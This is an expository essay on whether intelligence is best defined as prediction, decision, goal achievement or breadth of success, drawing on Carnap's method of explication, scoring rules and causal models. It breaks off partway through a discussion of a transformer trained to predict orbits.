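# Defining intelligence as observation, prediction and action, and what the definition leaves out

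## The definition, its parts and the standards for judging it

People call one another, some animals and, increasingly, machines intelligent, but they have long disagreed about what the word means. Psychologists have defined intelligence as good judgement, as the capacity to learn, as adjustment to one's surroundings and, in Edwin Boring's famous definition, as whatever intelligence tests measure. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) compared ten psychologists' definitions and found two recurring features: an individual dealing with an environment, and some notion of success or profit in doing so.

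One family of definitions joins those two features by treating intelligence as enhanced decision-making. On this view, an intelligent agent observes the world, predicts what will happen and acts on the prediction, and so decides better than it otherwise would. Whether this definition is adequate depends a good deal on what "predict", "act" and "better" mean.

### From observation to action and back

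A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella sees a dark sky in the west, remembers other dark skies, puts the chance of rain at a little over half, and takes the umbrella. The person later sees whether it rains, which slightly changes what they will predict from the next dark sky. Observation leads to prediction, prediction to action, and action to a new observation, which starts the loop again.

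The person is the *agent*, meaning any system that receives observations and selects actions. The *environment* is everything outside the agent that it observes and affects, here including the sky, the street and the umbrella. A *prediction* is a probability that the agent assigns to something it has not yet observed. The probability can be implicit, as when someone reaches for the umbrella without thinking but still behaves as if rain were likely. A *reaction* is an action that the current observation triggers, with or without a prediction, such as putting up the umbrella when the first drops land. An agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed into actions, for instance "carry the umbrella whenever the western sky is dark".

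A *world model* is information from which an agent could predict the results of its own possible actions. A forecast of rain alone is not a world model, because a person's actions don't affect whether it rains. A prediction of whether the person's clothes will get wet has to take their actions into account, because the result depends on whether they use an umbrella.

A *goal* is a condition that an agent's actions tend to bring about or preserve, such as dry clothes here. Goals can conflict, since an umbrella keeps you dry but is a nuisance to carry. *Utility* is a number that ranks outcomes by how much the agent prefers them. Being dry with free hands ranks highest, being dry with an umbrella comes next, and being soaked ranks lowest. *Reward* is a number the agent receives at each step, and the agent's task is to make the total large over time. Legg and Hutter illustrate reward with a game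 in which a machine tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses, before they settle, whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins, a reward of one dollar, and a wrong guess wins nothing. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is to guess "one" every time. With heavily biased coins, another guess does better, and a player can discover this by keeping count of the results. Legg and Hutter chose reward because it needs no common language, just as you can reward a dog with a treat without being able to explain the task to it.

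### Four claims that pass for one

Writers who connect intelligence with prediction and action make at least four different claims.

The simplest definition, called the prediction reading here, is that intelligence is accurate prediction. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, states it as "Intelligence is the ability to predict" and traces it to Hohwy's proposal that the brain's most crucial function is to predict its surroundings and reduce its errors. Gamez supports the definition and, according to Chen, argues that for an AI system built for one goal, predicting accurately and reaching the goal are the same thing. Under this definition, two people who both expect rain are rated equally, even if only one takes an umbrella. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) examines five established definitions of intelligence and concludes that prediction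 alone satisfies none of them.

On the decision reading, intelligence is prediction that an agent uses to choose its actions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, whose research at Google has included how complex programs can arise from random ones, holds this view. The Harvard Gazette's *artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) gives his definition as "the ability to predict and influence the future". In Poggio Lab's *interview blaise aguera y arcas*, he argues that brains exist to predict several futures, one for each thing the animal might do, and to pick the best one. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book on the dangers of AI, calls the same pair prediction and steering, where "steering" covers planning, deciding and getting around obstacles on the way to a destination.

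John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defined intelligence in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." This is the success reading, in which any computation that gets the agent to its goal counts, whether or not it involves prediction. McCarthy presumably included the word "computational" to exclude other things that help people reach their goals, such as physical strength or family wealth.

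Legg and Hutter judge intelligence by whether someone chooses the actions they would expect to lead to success, given what they know, so succeeding by luck doesn't count. In their example, a questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks of each one, "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player answers yes every time, but in the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern may say no and survive.

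Their own definition is the range reading: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turn this sentence into a mathematical measure. The definition adds breadth to McCarthy's, which they illustrate with chess. If someone had changed the rules, Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played him, would have been useless until its engineers rebuilt much of it.

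These claims do not each include the one before, because an agent can predict very well and achieve nothing, or achieve a good deal without predicting. A single sentence can still combine several of them. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines intelligence as a capacity to acquire, compress and use internal structure "so as to improve prediction, control, and robustness across a range of environments", which touches on all four and leaves open what happens when prediction improves but control does not. Defining intelligence as enhanced decision-making through observation and prediction is, taken literally, the decision reading, because decisions are what improve and prediction is the means.

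### Better than what?

"Enhanced" implies a comparison without specifying the baseline. Suppose it rains on three days in ten, carrying an umbrella causes one unit of bother, and getting soaked causes five. A poor forecast correctly predicts half the rainy days and wrongly predicts rain on one dry day in five. The average daily bother is then as follows.

| Policy | Average cost per day |
|---|---|
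| Never carry the umbrella | 1.50 |
| Toss a coin | 1.25 |
| Obey the poor forecast | 1.04 |
| Always carry the umbrella | 1.00 |
| Obey a perfect forecast | 0.30 |

Whether the poor forecast improves the person's decisions depends on what it is compared with. It leads to better decisions than flipping a coin, but slightly worse ones than always carrying the umbrella, which takes no observation.

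Intelligence tests use different baselines. An IQ score compares a person with other people. Test designers set the average at 100 and score everyone by their distance from it. Legg and Hutter think this is unsuitable for machines and want an absolute measure, because some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude and because the comparison group keeps changing as technology advances. The comparison group changes for humans too. Chen cites the Flynn effect, the rise in test scores from one generation to the next, which forces test developers to keep adjusting the scale.

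Another option is to measure from a baseline of no intelligence. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (2025) uses blind enumeration as that baseline, where a subject tries one possible answer after another. The subject eventually succeeds, but needs so many attempts that the paper treats the number as infinite. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of small puzzle games without instructions, uses both kinds of comparison. It scores players on how few moves they need the first time they play a game, relative to humans. It uses random play only to check the games. An automated run of a million random steps must fail to beat any level after the introductory one.

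The decision reading needs a slightly different baseline from these. If observing and predicting are supposed to explain why an agent decides well, the natural comparison is with the best the same agent could have done without them. This standard is demanding, and the poor forecast in the umbrella example fails to meet it. The best the agent could do there without observing or predicting is the fixed habit, at 1.00.

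### Why usefulness decides

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a procedure he called explication, which replaces a vague everyday concept (the *explicandum*) with a more exact one (the *explicatum*). Because the old concept is vague, the question of whether the new one is right or wrong has, in Carnap's words, "no clear-cut answer". On his view, we should ask whether each of the four readings is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than the alternatives, rather than which one is true.

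Carnap's example was the word "fish", which in everyday use once covered whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes whales because it let them state more general laws, not because sailors had been using the word wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, points out that one concept can have several explicata at once, for different purposes.

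Carnap named four criteria for a good explicatum, and Chen uses them to rank six definitions of intelligence for the single purpose of comparing humans fairly with AI systems.

The first standard is similarity to ordinary use, which means that the new concept should fit most of the cases in which people already use the old one, though considerable differences are allowable. Defining intelligence as a person's time over 100 metres clearly fails this standard. Chen finds subtler failures in definitions that are too narrow or too broad. Defining intelligence as an IQ score excludes infants and cats, because they cannot take the test, while defining it as adaptation to an environment includes bacteria and perhaps viruses.

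Carnap used "exactness" to mean clear rules of use that connect the concept with the rest of science, as molecular motion does for temperature. Chen faults a dictionary that explains intelligence through the ability to "understand and learn well", since "understand" is no clearer than the word it explains. Chen also asks that the terms mean the same for people and machines, which Carnap had no reason to consider. "Memory" does not, since in a computer it is something an engineer can add.

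A concept is fruitful if it can be used to state general laws. Only later research can confirm this, so Chen looks for two early signs: whether researchers can test for the property at reasonable cost, and whether subjects that do better on the test also tend to do better in similar situations outside it. Defining a concept numerically helps, but doesn't guarantee that it will be fruitful. Carnap recalled psychologists who had defined a quantity by an exact test, found no laws connecting it with anything else, and dropped it.

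Simplicity matters least. Carnap brought it in to choose between concepts that do about equally well on the other three counts.

The criteria can conflict. Defining intelligence as the speed at which someone solves a thousand equations is exact and simple, but hardly anybody uses the word that way. For Chen, a definition fails if it is seriously deficient on any of the four criteria. This is stricter than Carnap's approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not present the list as complete or its criteria as necessary. The reading of intelligence as prediction does well on fruitfulness and simplicity but badly on similarity, so Chen amends it to include benefiting from one's predictions.

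Peter Strawson objected to the whole procedure, writing that replacing a puzzling concept with a tidy one is "to change the subject". Carnap answered that many old questions were puzzling only because ordinary language is imprecise, and that such questions deserve to disappear. His reply works when the old question really was confused. It will not satisfy someone who asks whether a machine is intelligent because they want to know whether it understands anything. Similarity to the ordinary concept will matter more to that person than to an engineer building a test.

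Carnap found that scholars who accused one another of defining probability badly were often defining different things. Some meant the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, and others meant how often an event occurs in the long run. He thought that no broader concept covered both. Something similar may be true of intelligence, in which case the prediction reading and the success reading are more like answers to separate questions than rival answers to the same one.

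### Defined like an engine

All four readings define intelligence by what a thing does rather than by how it works inside. *If Anyone Builds It* compares intelligence to engines. A rocket engine, an electric motor and the muscles of a hamster in a wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but all are engines because each converts some other form of energy into motion. In the same way, the book counts anything that does the work of intelligence as intelligent, however it works inside. The stock market does the work of prediction for share prices, and the chess program Stockfish does the work of steering on a chessboard, though neither resembles the other or a brain. Legg and Hutter similarly treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, without requiring any particular set of them.

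The alternative is to look inside. One could demand certain parts, say a module for learning and another for deliberation. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes something more abstract, which depends on how compactly a system produces its answers. Choi's "intelligence density" is

I = log N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce, meaning outputs that nobody could work out from one another, and C is the length of a complete description of the system, in bits. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each. Its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01, and a bigger table does worse, because C grows with every entry while log N hardly moves. A short program for multiplication keeps the same C however long the numbers become, so its density rises without limit. Choi says that such a program *knows*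 multiplication and that the table has only memorised it.

The two approaches disagree about systems that behave alike. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Judged only by the work it does, the machine converses as well as anyone. Choi calculates that a table covering conversations of 100 words, from a vocabulary of 10,000, would need some 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, which puts its density at practically zero. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, far too few to store such a table, so this case will never arise in practice. A common real case is an electronic circuit that adds 32-bit numbers. It gives the same sums as a general program for addition, for every pair of numbers it can accept. Choi counts the program as having knowledge of addition, but not the circuit, because longer numbers would require a bigger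 circuit.

Anyone who tries longer numbers can also see that difference from outside. The range reading therefore captures much of what Choi's measure captures, without examining a system's internals. It cannot distinguish two systems that would behave alike in every environment, and anyone who cares about that distinction has a reason to reject all definitions of the engine type.

Consciousness is the obvious candidate for such a distinction, and definitions by work deliberately leave it out. A hamster's muscles can turn a wheel whether or not the hamster is conscious. If Anyone Builds It explicitly tells readers not to take "artificial intelligence" to mean "artificial consciousness". Definitions that look inside the system do not necessarily include consciousness either. Choi sets it aside as a separate question, and Chen leaves its relation to intelligence open. A system may therefore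 satisfy any of the four readings whether or not it is conscious. Anyone who uses "intelligent" partly to mean "aware" will find something missing, and can object under Carnap's first criterion.

### Five test cases

A definition shows its character at the edges, and five cases between them cover most of the edges that matter here.

A thermostat holds a room at its *set point*, the target value a regulator maintains, say 20 °C. It switches the heating on when the room is colder and off when the room is warm enough. This is *negative feedback*, in which the gap between the current and target values drives an action that reduces the gap. A simple thermostat makes no forecast. Whether it has a goal depends on what having a goal means. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* contains notes on an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. In Sutton's view, which borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system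 has a goal when thinking of it that way is useful to an observer. The resident of the house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the room warm, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its wiring.

A weather forecasting system, by contrast, predicts but does not act. It may forecast tomorrow's weather correctly more often than any human. Chen thinks it is obvious that most people would not call it intelligent, and counts this against the prediction reading.

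A bacterium keeps itself alive by *homeostasis*, holding vital quantities near their set points despite disturbance. Many bacteria also swim towards food, following a rising concentration of nutrients and changing direction at random when they lose the trail. Legg and Hutter remark that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if intelligence were measured by survival or number of offspring.

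Stockfish, a chess program, steers a chessboard towards checkmate better than any human can, but it does nothing else. McCarthy criticised chess programs for "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding", and thought that beating a world champion by brute force required examining 200 million positions a second. If we judge intelligence only by success within chess, this criticism is irrelevant. It matters if the definition also includes range or efficiency.

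The last example is a seventeen-year-old planning a career, who studies chemistry to get into medical school and become a doctor. Chemistry and medical school are *instrumental goals*, which the student pursues as means to something else. Being a doctor may be a *final goal*, pursued for its own sake, or a means to something the student can't yet name. The *horizon*, how far ahead an agent's goals reach, is decades long, feedback is slow, and the student may want something else by thirty. Legg and Hutter suggest that people seldom plan further ahead than the number of years they have already lived. By that rule of thumb, the student's plans would extend only to about age thirty-four, before most of a medical career.

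## Whether accurate prediction is enough

The weather forecasting system predicts very well and does nothing else, which makes it an awkward case for the view that intelligence is simply prediction. Several researchers still hold versions of this view. Gamez (2025), in *P*, starts from the hypothesis that prediction is "the most important component of intelligence" and builds a measure on it. According to Chen, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2022) argued that accurate prediction is a good approximation of intelligence. Agüera y Arcas (2025) goes furthest in *What is Intelligence?*, arguing that intelligence is the same thing as prediction, not just a side effect of solving it.

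### Why prediction looks like the core

Tjøstheim and Stephens begin with animals, whose nerves and muscles take time to respond. A lion that runs to where the antelope is now will arrive too late, so it has to run to where the antelope will be. Prediction also saves energy. In a later paper, *Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control Guided by Accurate Prediction*, Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025) describe how animals with better internal models try out actions in their heads before performing them. They divide accuracy into trueness, which is how well a prediction matches the world, and precision, which is how detailed it is. A predator that expects some prey at the waterhole today may be right, but one that expects antelope there at dawn can plan for them. On this account, general intelligence is the ability to use a prediction outside the setting in which the animal learned it, as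 New Caledonian crows do when they adapt their tools to new surroundings.

Gamez appeals to neuroscience and to intelligence tests. According to predictive theories of the brain, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below and receives information about its errors, which would explain why more connections run down the hierarchy than up. In *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, an earlier version of the same project, Gamez admits there is little evidence for these theories but thinks they fit our experience well.

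The evidence from tests is firmer. A Raven's matrix is a grid of figures with one missing. The shapes might change along each row while the number of dots grows down each column. HED's *Raven's Progressive Matrices*, an entry in a standard vocabulary for describing psychology experiments, explains that solving an item means extracting the rules and using them to predict the missing figure. Performance on these puzzles is strongly linked to general intelligence, so Gamez, quoted by Chen, concludes that better predictors are likely to have higher IQs.

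That conclusion is probably true, but it doesn't settle much. The missing figure is a prediction only in the sense that the test-taker has not yet seen it, and the same is true of the answer to any exam question. Gamez does use the word this broadly, to include predictions about the Big Bang or about which name belongs to a face. Using the word so broadly makes it safer to say that intelligence is prediction, but the statement then rules out less. A Raven's test also cannot distinguish people who predict well from people who also act well on their predictions, because everyone who takes it wants the right answer and ticking a box takes no skill.

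Gamez makes a better argument with an example in which two agents want to move a heavy rock 50 metres. They work out equally good plans, but only one is strong enough to carry the plan out. A measure based on achieving goals would rate the stronger agent as more intelligent. Goals also vary in how much thought they need. Gamez points out that drinking beer and watching Netflix are very rewarding but have almost nothing to do with IQ. Measuring prediction separates what an agent understands from its strength and preferences.

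### Scoring a forecast

Another advantage of prediction is that it can be scored objectively, which Carnap would have counted under exactness. *If Anyone Builds It* explains how, using an AI that is learning to forecast the colour of the sky. If the AI's score is the number it gave to the colour that turned up, it soon learns to give every colour an enormous number. The obvious correction is to make the numbers add up to 100%.

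This is still not enough, because the forecaster can score higher by exaggerating its confidence. Suppose it believes there is an 80% chance of blue. If it honestly reports 80% for blue and 20% for anything else, it scores 0.8 on eight days in ten and 0.2 on the other two, an average of 0.68. (The book's website prints 0.64, an arithmetic slip.) If it claims to be certain of blue, it scores 1 on eight days in ten and 0 on the other two, an average of 0.80.

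The remedy is to score the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a perfect forecast scores zero and any other forecast has a negative score. As the probability approaches zero, the score falls without limit. The table gives both average scores, using natural logarithms, for a forecaster who believes the probability is 80%.

| Reported chance of blue | Average score, stated probability | Average score, logarithm |
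|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.50 |
| 95% | 0.77 | −0.64 |
| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity |

A forecaster who reports 100% gains a little on each blue day and loses everything on the first grey one. More generally, someone who believes *p* and reports *q* can expect an average logarithmic score of

p ln q + (1 − p) ln (1 − q)

The slope of this expression as *q* changes is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so an honest forecast gets the highest average score. The simpler rule gives an average score of pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is a straight line in *q*. When *p* is more than one half, this score rises until *q* reaches 100%.

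Other formulas also reward honesty, but only the logarithm does so while giving the same total however the question is divided. If the forecaster puts the chance of a blue sky at 80%, and the chance of dry ground under a blue sky at 90%, the chance of both is 72%. If the day turns out blue and dry, the separate scores are −0.22 and −0.11, which add up to −0.33, the logarithm of 0.72. The rule also covers implicit predictions, such as those of a person who would be mildly surprised by a grey sky and astonished by a black one.

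The same mathematics explains why good predictors come to agree. If the sky turns out blue on 80% of the days that look like this one, a forecaster gets the best available average score by reporting 80%. Two forecasters who have the same evidence and keep improving their scores will therefore approach the same figure, even if one is a neural network and the other a person. Bad forecasters don't tend to agree, since there are many ways to be wrong. Goals don't converge in this way either, since two generals on opposite sides can agree about who is going to win and want opposite things. This is a strong reason to prefer prediction for comparing people, animals and machines on one scale, because an assessor can mark a forecast without knowing what the forecaster wants.

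### From accuracy to a measure

Anyone can get a logarithmic score close to zero, the perfect score, by predicting only easy events such as sunrises, so a good score alone doesn't measure intelligence. Gamez's measure is meant to correct for this by counting the difficulty of predictions as well as their accuracy.

His agent assigns probabilities to its own future inputs rather than to events in the outside world. He chose inputs because it would be unfair to mark a person on the pattern of smells in a room, or a dog on colours that it cannot see. The measure then compares the agent's probabilities with the true ones, using a formula called the Hellinger distance, *H*, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Where the true chance of something is 80%, a forecast of 80% gets a full mark of 1 and a forecast of 95% gets about 0.83. The agent's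 score in one environment is

(K / L) × the sum of (1 − H)

where the sum runs over all its predictions in every situation that it can tell apart, *L* is the length of those predictions when written out, and *K* is their length after compression. A long list of identical sunrise forecasts compresses to almost nothing, so it earns almost nothing. A similar correction applies when Gamez adds up several environments. Two nearly identical mazes count roughly as one, so an agent can't double its intelligence by solving the same problem twice.

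Gamez tried the earlier version on a simulated agent in a set of mazes. To find the true probabilities, he switched off the agent's learning and had it try every possible movement from every location. He then switched learning back on and tracked the score as the agent explored. The 2025 version adds an agent that predicts time series. These experiments show that the calculation can be done for small systems, but a maze agent's level of intelligence isn't known independently, so the result can't be checked against it.

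Gamez himself found a flaw in the measure. A system could create a huge number of internal counters that each go up by one at every step, and predict them all perfectly. The correction for complexity makes each counter worth very little, but the total is still large because there are so many counters and they are available in every environment. He suggests weighting each prediction by how closely it is connected to the outside world. This would probably work, but it requires someone to judge which predictions matter, which the accuracy score was supposed to make unnecessary.

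### The argument from language models

Agüera y Arcas came to his view because a prediction system surprised him. In 2015 his team at Google was working on the software that suggests the next word on Android phone keyboards. He told Poggio Lab that he knew nobody at the time who claimed that next-word prediction would lead to general intelligence. In the online edition of his book, from Antikythera, he recalls that researchers regarded text prediction as "AI complete", meaning that doing it well would require general intelligence. You need a little physics to finish a sentence about an ice cube left in hot tea, and some understanding of people to finish one about a woman who has just read her husband's letters. Researchers therefore expected that the predictors would always be mediocre.

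By 2021 Google had LaMDA, a much larger next-word predictor trained on a vast collection of internet text. Agüera y Arcas found that it could write a short working program that was not in its training data, explain why a joke was funny, and apply a new concept he had just defined for it. He told Crockett (2025), in *Is There Anything "Artificial" About Artificial Intelligence?*, that the success of such models is "a very powerful vindication" of the idea that brains evolved to predict.

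Agüera y Arcas explains the link between prediction and understanding by compression. Like Choi, he uses the example of multiplication: a system without room to memorise every product has to find a method for calculating them. He argues that a system must therefore understand in order to predict a great deal with limited storage. Finally, he defines intelligence by the work it does, as one would define an engine, and concludes that a system that behaves intelligently on every test we can devise is intelligent.

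If all of this is true, training a system to predict can produce intelligence, a discovery that contradicted what most experts expected. But this doesn't show that prediction and intelligence are the same thing, just as rowing can strengthen a back without being the same thing as a strong back.

LaMDA also did more than predict. As Agüera y Arcas points out to Crockett, a language model emits the words it predicts, and these become part of the text from which it predicts the next ones. Some procedure has to select one word from a list of probabilities, and this selection is an action in the previous section's terms because it changes everything that comes after it. Without this step, the same network would be just as accurate, but it would produce only lists of probabilities and could not tell a joke. Many later chatbots have also been trained further on people's ratings of their answers,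 so next-word prediction alone doesn't explain everything they do.

Agüera y Arcas probably wouldn't object to this, since in his account brains predict a future for each available action and pick the better one. But then his "prediction" already includes choosing, which makes his thesis closer to the decision reading than it sounds.

### Two people, one umbrella

In Chen's example, two people both foresee rain, but only one takes an umbrella. Under the plainer version of the definition, they are still equally intelligent.

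Gamez could reply as he does about the rock. Perhaps Ben owns no umbrella, or likes walking in the rain, and in either case it seems right to rate him equal to Ana. Suppose instead that Ben has an umbrella by the door and hates getting wet. He may have foreseen the rain but not that he would be soaked. That is a failure of prediction, and a measure that covered the consequences of a person's own actions would detect it, though an accurate forecast need not include those consequences. Or he may have foreseen the soaking as well and walked out without it anyway. On the prediction reading, he is then as intelligent as Ana. Some people will accept this, since we do say that clever people do stupid things. But it would mean that intelligence might never show in anything a person does.

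The weather system is a weaker objection than Ben, because it is narrow as well as passive. Gamez rates intelligence relative to a set of environments, so he can give the system a high mark for weather and almost nothing elsewhere, which is not absurd. Many people would call a system intelligent if it could forecast anything they asked about, from election results to which of two treatments would cure a patient, even if it never acted on its forecasts. Their reluctance to call the weather system intelligent may be due more to its narrow range than to its inability to act.

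Creativity is harder to explain as prediction. Someone with ten errands can do them in 3,628,800 orders. With perfect prediction, you could work out how long any given order would take, but somebody still has to suggest a good one. Chen makes the same point with two students working on a math problem. A student who comes up with ten solutions is more likely to find an elegant one than a student who comes up with one or two, even if both are equally good at judging where a line of reasoning will lead. A defender of prediction could reply that a system can generate good ideas by predicting what an expert would do next, which is more or less how a language model writes a program. This works well where there are experts to learn from, but it is less clear what the system should predict when nobody has solved the problem yet.

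Learning is easier to fit into a definition based on prediction. Gamez calls an agent's current score its crystallised intelligence and defines its fluid intelligence as the rate at which that score changes, so an agent that learns faster has higher fluid intelligence. Learning speed needs this separate measure because accuracy alone doesn't show it. Two students who have mastered a subject will make the same predictions, even if one needed ten examples and the other ten thousand.

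Chen amends the prediction reading by defining intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction." He calls the added part gainability and divides it into two abilities: thinking of possible actions, and judging how good the resulting situations would be. Ben now scores lower than Ana, and the inventive student scores higher than the other. Chen says that Tjøstheim and Stephens left benefit out because it depends too much on who is judging. When an animal licks its wound, an observer who thinks that licking helps wounds heal will call the behaviour intelligent, but one who thinks that it causes infection will not. Chen replies that the everyday concept of intelligence is partly subjective anyway. He also says that we would still call someone highly intelligent if they were good at thinking of possible actions but poor at predicting. In that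 case accurate prediction is no longer a requirement, and Chen has replaced the prediction reading with a different definition.

Tjøstheim and Stephens have since moved in a similar direction. With Poth, they now describe intelligent behaviour as adaptive control guided by accurate prediction. They write that "prediction alone is not sufficient", because an animal must also be able to carry its predictions over into new settings. A crow that hides food under leaves in a forest, for example, has to find something else to cover it with on a riverbank. They also make the accuracy of a prediction depend on how useful it is for action. This answers the umbrella objection but gives up the main attraction of the prediction reading, which is its objectivity. The logarithmic score can be objective because it takes no account of what a forecast is for.

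### Can anything only predict?

Another defense of the prediction reading is that nobody can predict very well without also planning and choosing. If that is true, cases like Ben's are rare or impossible among the best predictors, and measuring prediction will also capture the rest of intelligence.

If Anyone Builds It argues that predicting well involves steering, as part of a warning that a superhuman AI that only predicts would not be a safe alternative to one that acts. Good predictions about the physical world often depend on theories, and theories depend on experiments. Someone has to design the apparatus, notice halfway through building it that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. Even sitting still and thinking involves choosing which thoughts to pursue and in what order. In the book's terms, all of this is steering toward accuracy.

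This is convincing as a claim about how to become a better predictor, but less convincing as a claim about every good predictor, because one system can steer while another predicts. People chose where to put the weather stations, launched the satellites and worked out the physics, and the forecasting program benefits from their choices without making any itself. LaMDA likewise learned from text written by people who had already done the experiments. A pure predictor is therefore hard to build only where the knowledge it needs does not exist yet, or where it has to direct its own calculations.

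Even there, the argument supports the prediction reading less than it seems to. Planning an experiment and planning a walk to work that avoids the rain use many of the same skills, so a predictor that can do the first could probably do the second if given that goal. A high score for prediction would then be good evidence of wider intelligence, which may be all that Gamez needs for his measure. But it would be good evidence because planning and choosing had contributed to the score, and a definition that mentions only prediction leaves them out. This may be why the whole weather service, which sends aircraft into hurricanes because measurements from inside the storm improve the forecast, is easier to call intelligent than the program that turns those measurements into a map.

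## Prediction without causal understanding

A weather forecasting program can rely on patterns alone because its forecasts don't affect the weather. Anyone who acts on a pattern takes a further risk, because the action may stop the pattern from holding.

A barometer's needle drops when the air pressure falls, which usually happens before a storm. Suppose storms occur on 20% of days, and the needle is low on 90% of storm days and 10% of other days. In 1,000 days, there will be about 200 storm days, and the needle will be low on about 180 of them. It will also be low on about 80 of the 800 calm days. So about 180 of the 260 days with a low needle, or 69%, will have a storm.

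Now suppose the owner opens the case and pushes the needle down with a finger. The needle is in the same place as before, but the chance of a storm is still 20%, because pushing the needle does not change the air pressure.

Looking at the needle is an *observation*, which leaves everything as it was. Pushing it is an *intervention*, a change that someone imposes from outside. The usual notation marks interventions with the word "do":

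P(storm | needle low) = 0.69

P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.20

The second figure comes from writing the probability of each kind of day as P(storm) × P(needle | storm) and deleting the factor for whatever the intervention has fixed. The finger now determines where the needle is, so P(needle | storm) is removed, leaving P(storm), which is 20%.

This works only if the factors follow the direction of cause and effect, which the weather records don't reveal. The same records fit P(needle) × P(storm | needle) equally well, with a low needle on 26% of days, and a storm on 69% of those days and about 3% of the rest. If a finger pushes the needle low, deleting the needle's factor from this version leaves a 69% chance of a storm, as if the push had caused it. The two models give the same probabilities for everything a passive observer can see, so no scoring rule for forecasts can distinguish them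 on that evidence.

A defender of the prediction reading could count a wrong guess about the pushed needle as a bad prediction, like Ben's failure to foresee his soaking. But that means scoring a predictor on how well it predicts the results of actions, including actions nobody has taken yet, and a long record of accurate forecasts doesn't show that it can do this.

### What it takes to adapt

Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so someone who uses the barometer only to decide whether to take one can rely on the 69% figure until something changes. If getting soaked is two and a half times as bad as carrying the umbrella, the umbrella is worth taking when the chance of a storm is above 40%. Now suppose a child starts pushing the needle low on some mornings, whatever the weather. If this happens on one morning in ten, a low needle means a 54% chance of a storm. If it happens on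 half of all mornings, the chance is 30%. An owner who knows how often the child does this should stop relying on a low needle once it happens on more than about 28% of mornings, but an owner who thought the needle caused storms would keep taking the umbrella however often the child pushed it.

A neighbour who saw only the umbrella could therefore work out which of the two models the owner believed. The neighbour could also learn something about the probabilities in that model from the exact point at which the owner changed policy.

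Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, meaning which quantities influence which, and with what probabilities. They assume that the agent's best policy is known under any intervention or random mixture of interventions, and they use the points where the policy switches to reconstruct the model, including quantities the agent never observes. If the agent falls slightly short of the best policy, the errors in the model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may miss some weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with the causal model has enough information to find the best policy after any such change.

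The theorem depends on several assumptions. The agent's decision must not alter the parts of the environment on which its success depends, as taking an umbrella doesn't alter the weather. The best policy must depend on how the environment behaves, or there would be nothing to adapt to. The agent must also know what has changed, as the owner knows about the child. This last assumption weakens the theorem little, because any knowledge an agent needs for announced changes it also needs for unannounced ones. Exceptions arise only in finely tuned environments, such as those where a quantity affects how widely the results vary but never their average.

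The demanding condition is that the agent must do well under every mixture of interventions on every relevant quantity, which presumably no human does. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that adapts to fewer changes to have a less complete causal model. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them at random, so has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

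The assumption about decisions rules out much of what we ordinarily call acting, such as moving a chess piece. Richens and Everitt thought it mainly simplified the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, establishes the result "even under mediation", meaning for decisions that work by changing the environment. A separate theorem, discussed later, covers agents that pursue goals over several steps.

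The agent has "learned" a causal model only in the sense that its choices contain the same information as one. It need not consult such a model. An enormous table listing the right response to every change would qualify, just as Ned Block's conversation machine would qualify as a good talker. The theorem is still good support for the range reading of intelligence, because achieving goals in many altered versions of an environment requires knowing what causes what there, while forecasting an unchanging environment does not.

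### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) points out that Newton's laws also apply to cannonballs, tides and satellite launches. An ellipse fitted to a planet's past positions can't be used to predict where the planet would go if something pushed it.

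Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network trained only to predict orbits, as Kepler could, would also learn Newton's laws. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the design behind most language models, to predict the next position in each sequence. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

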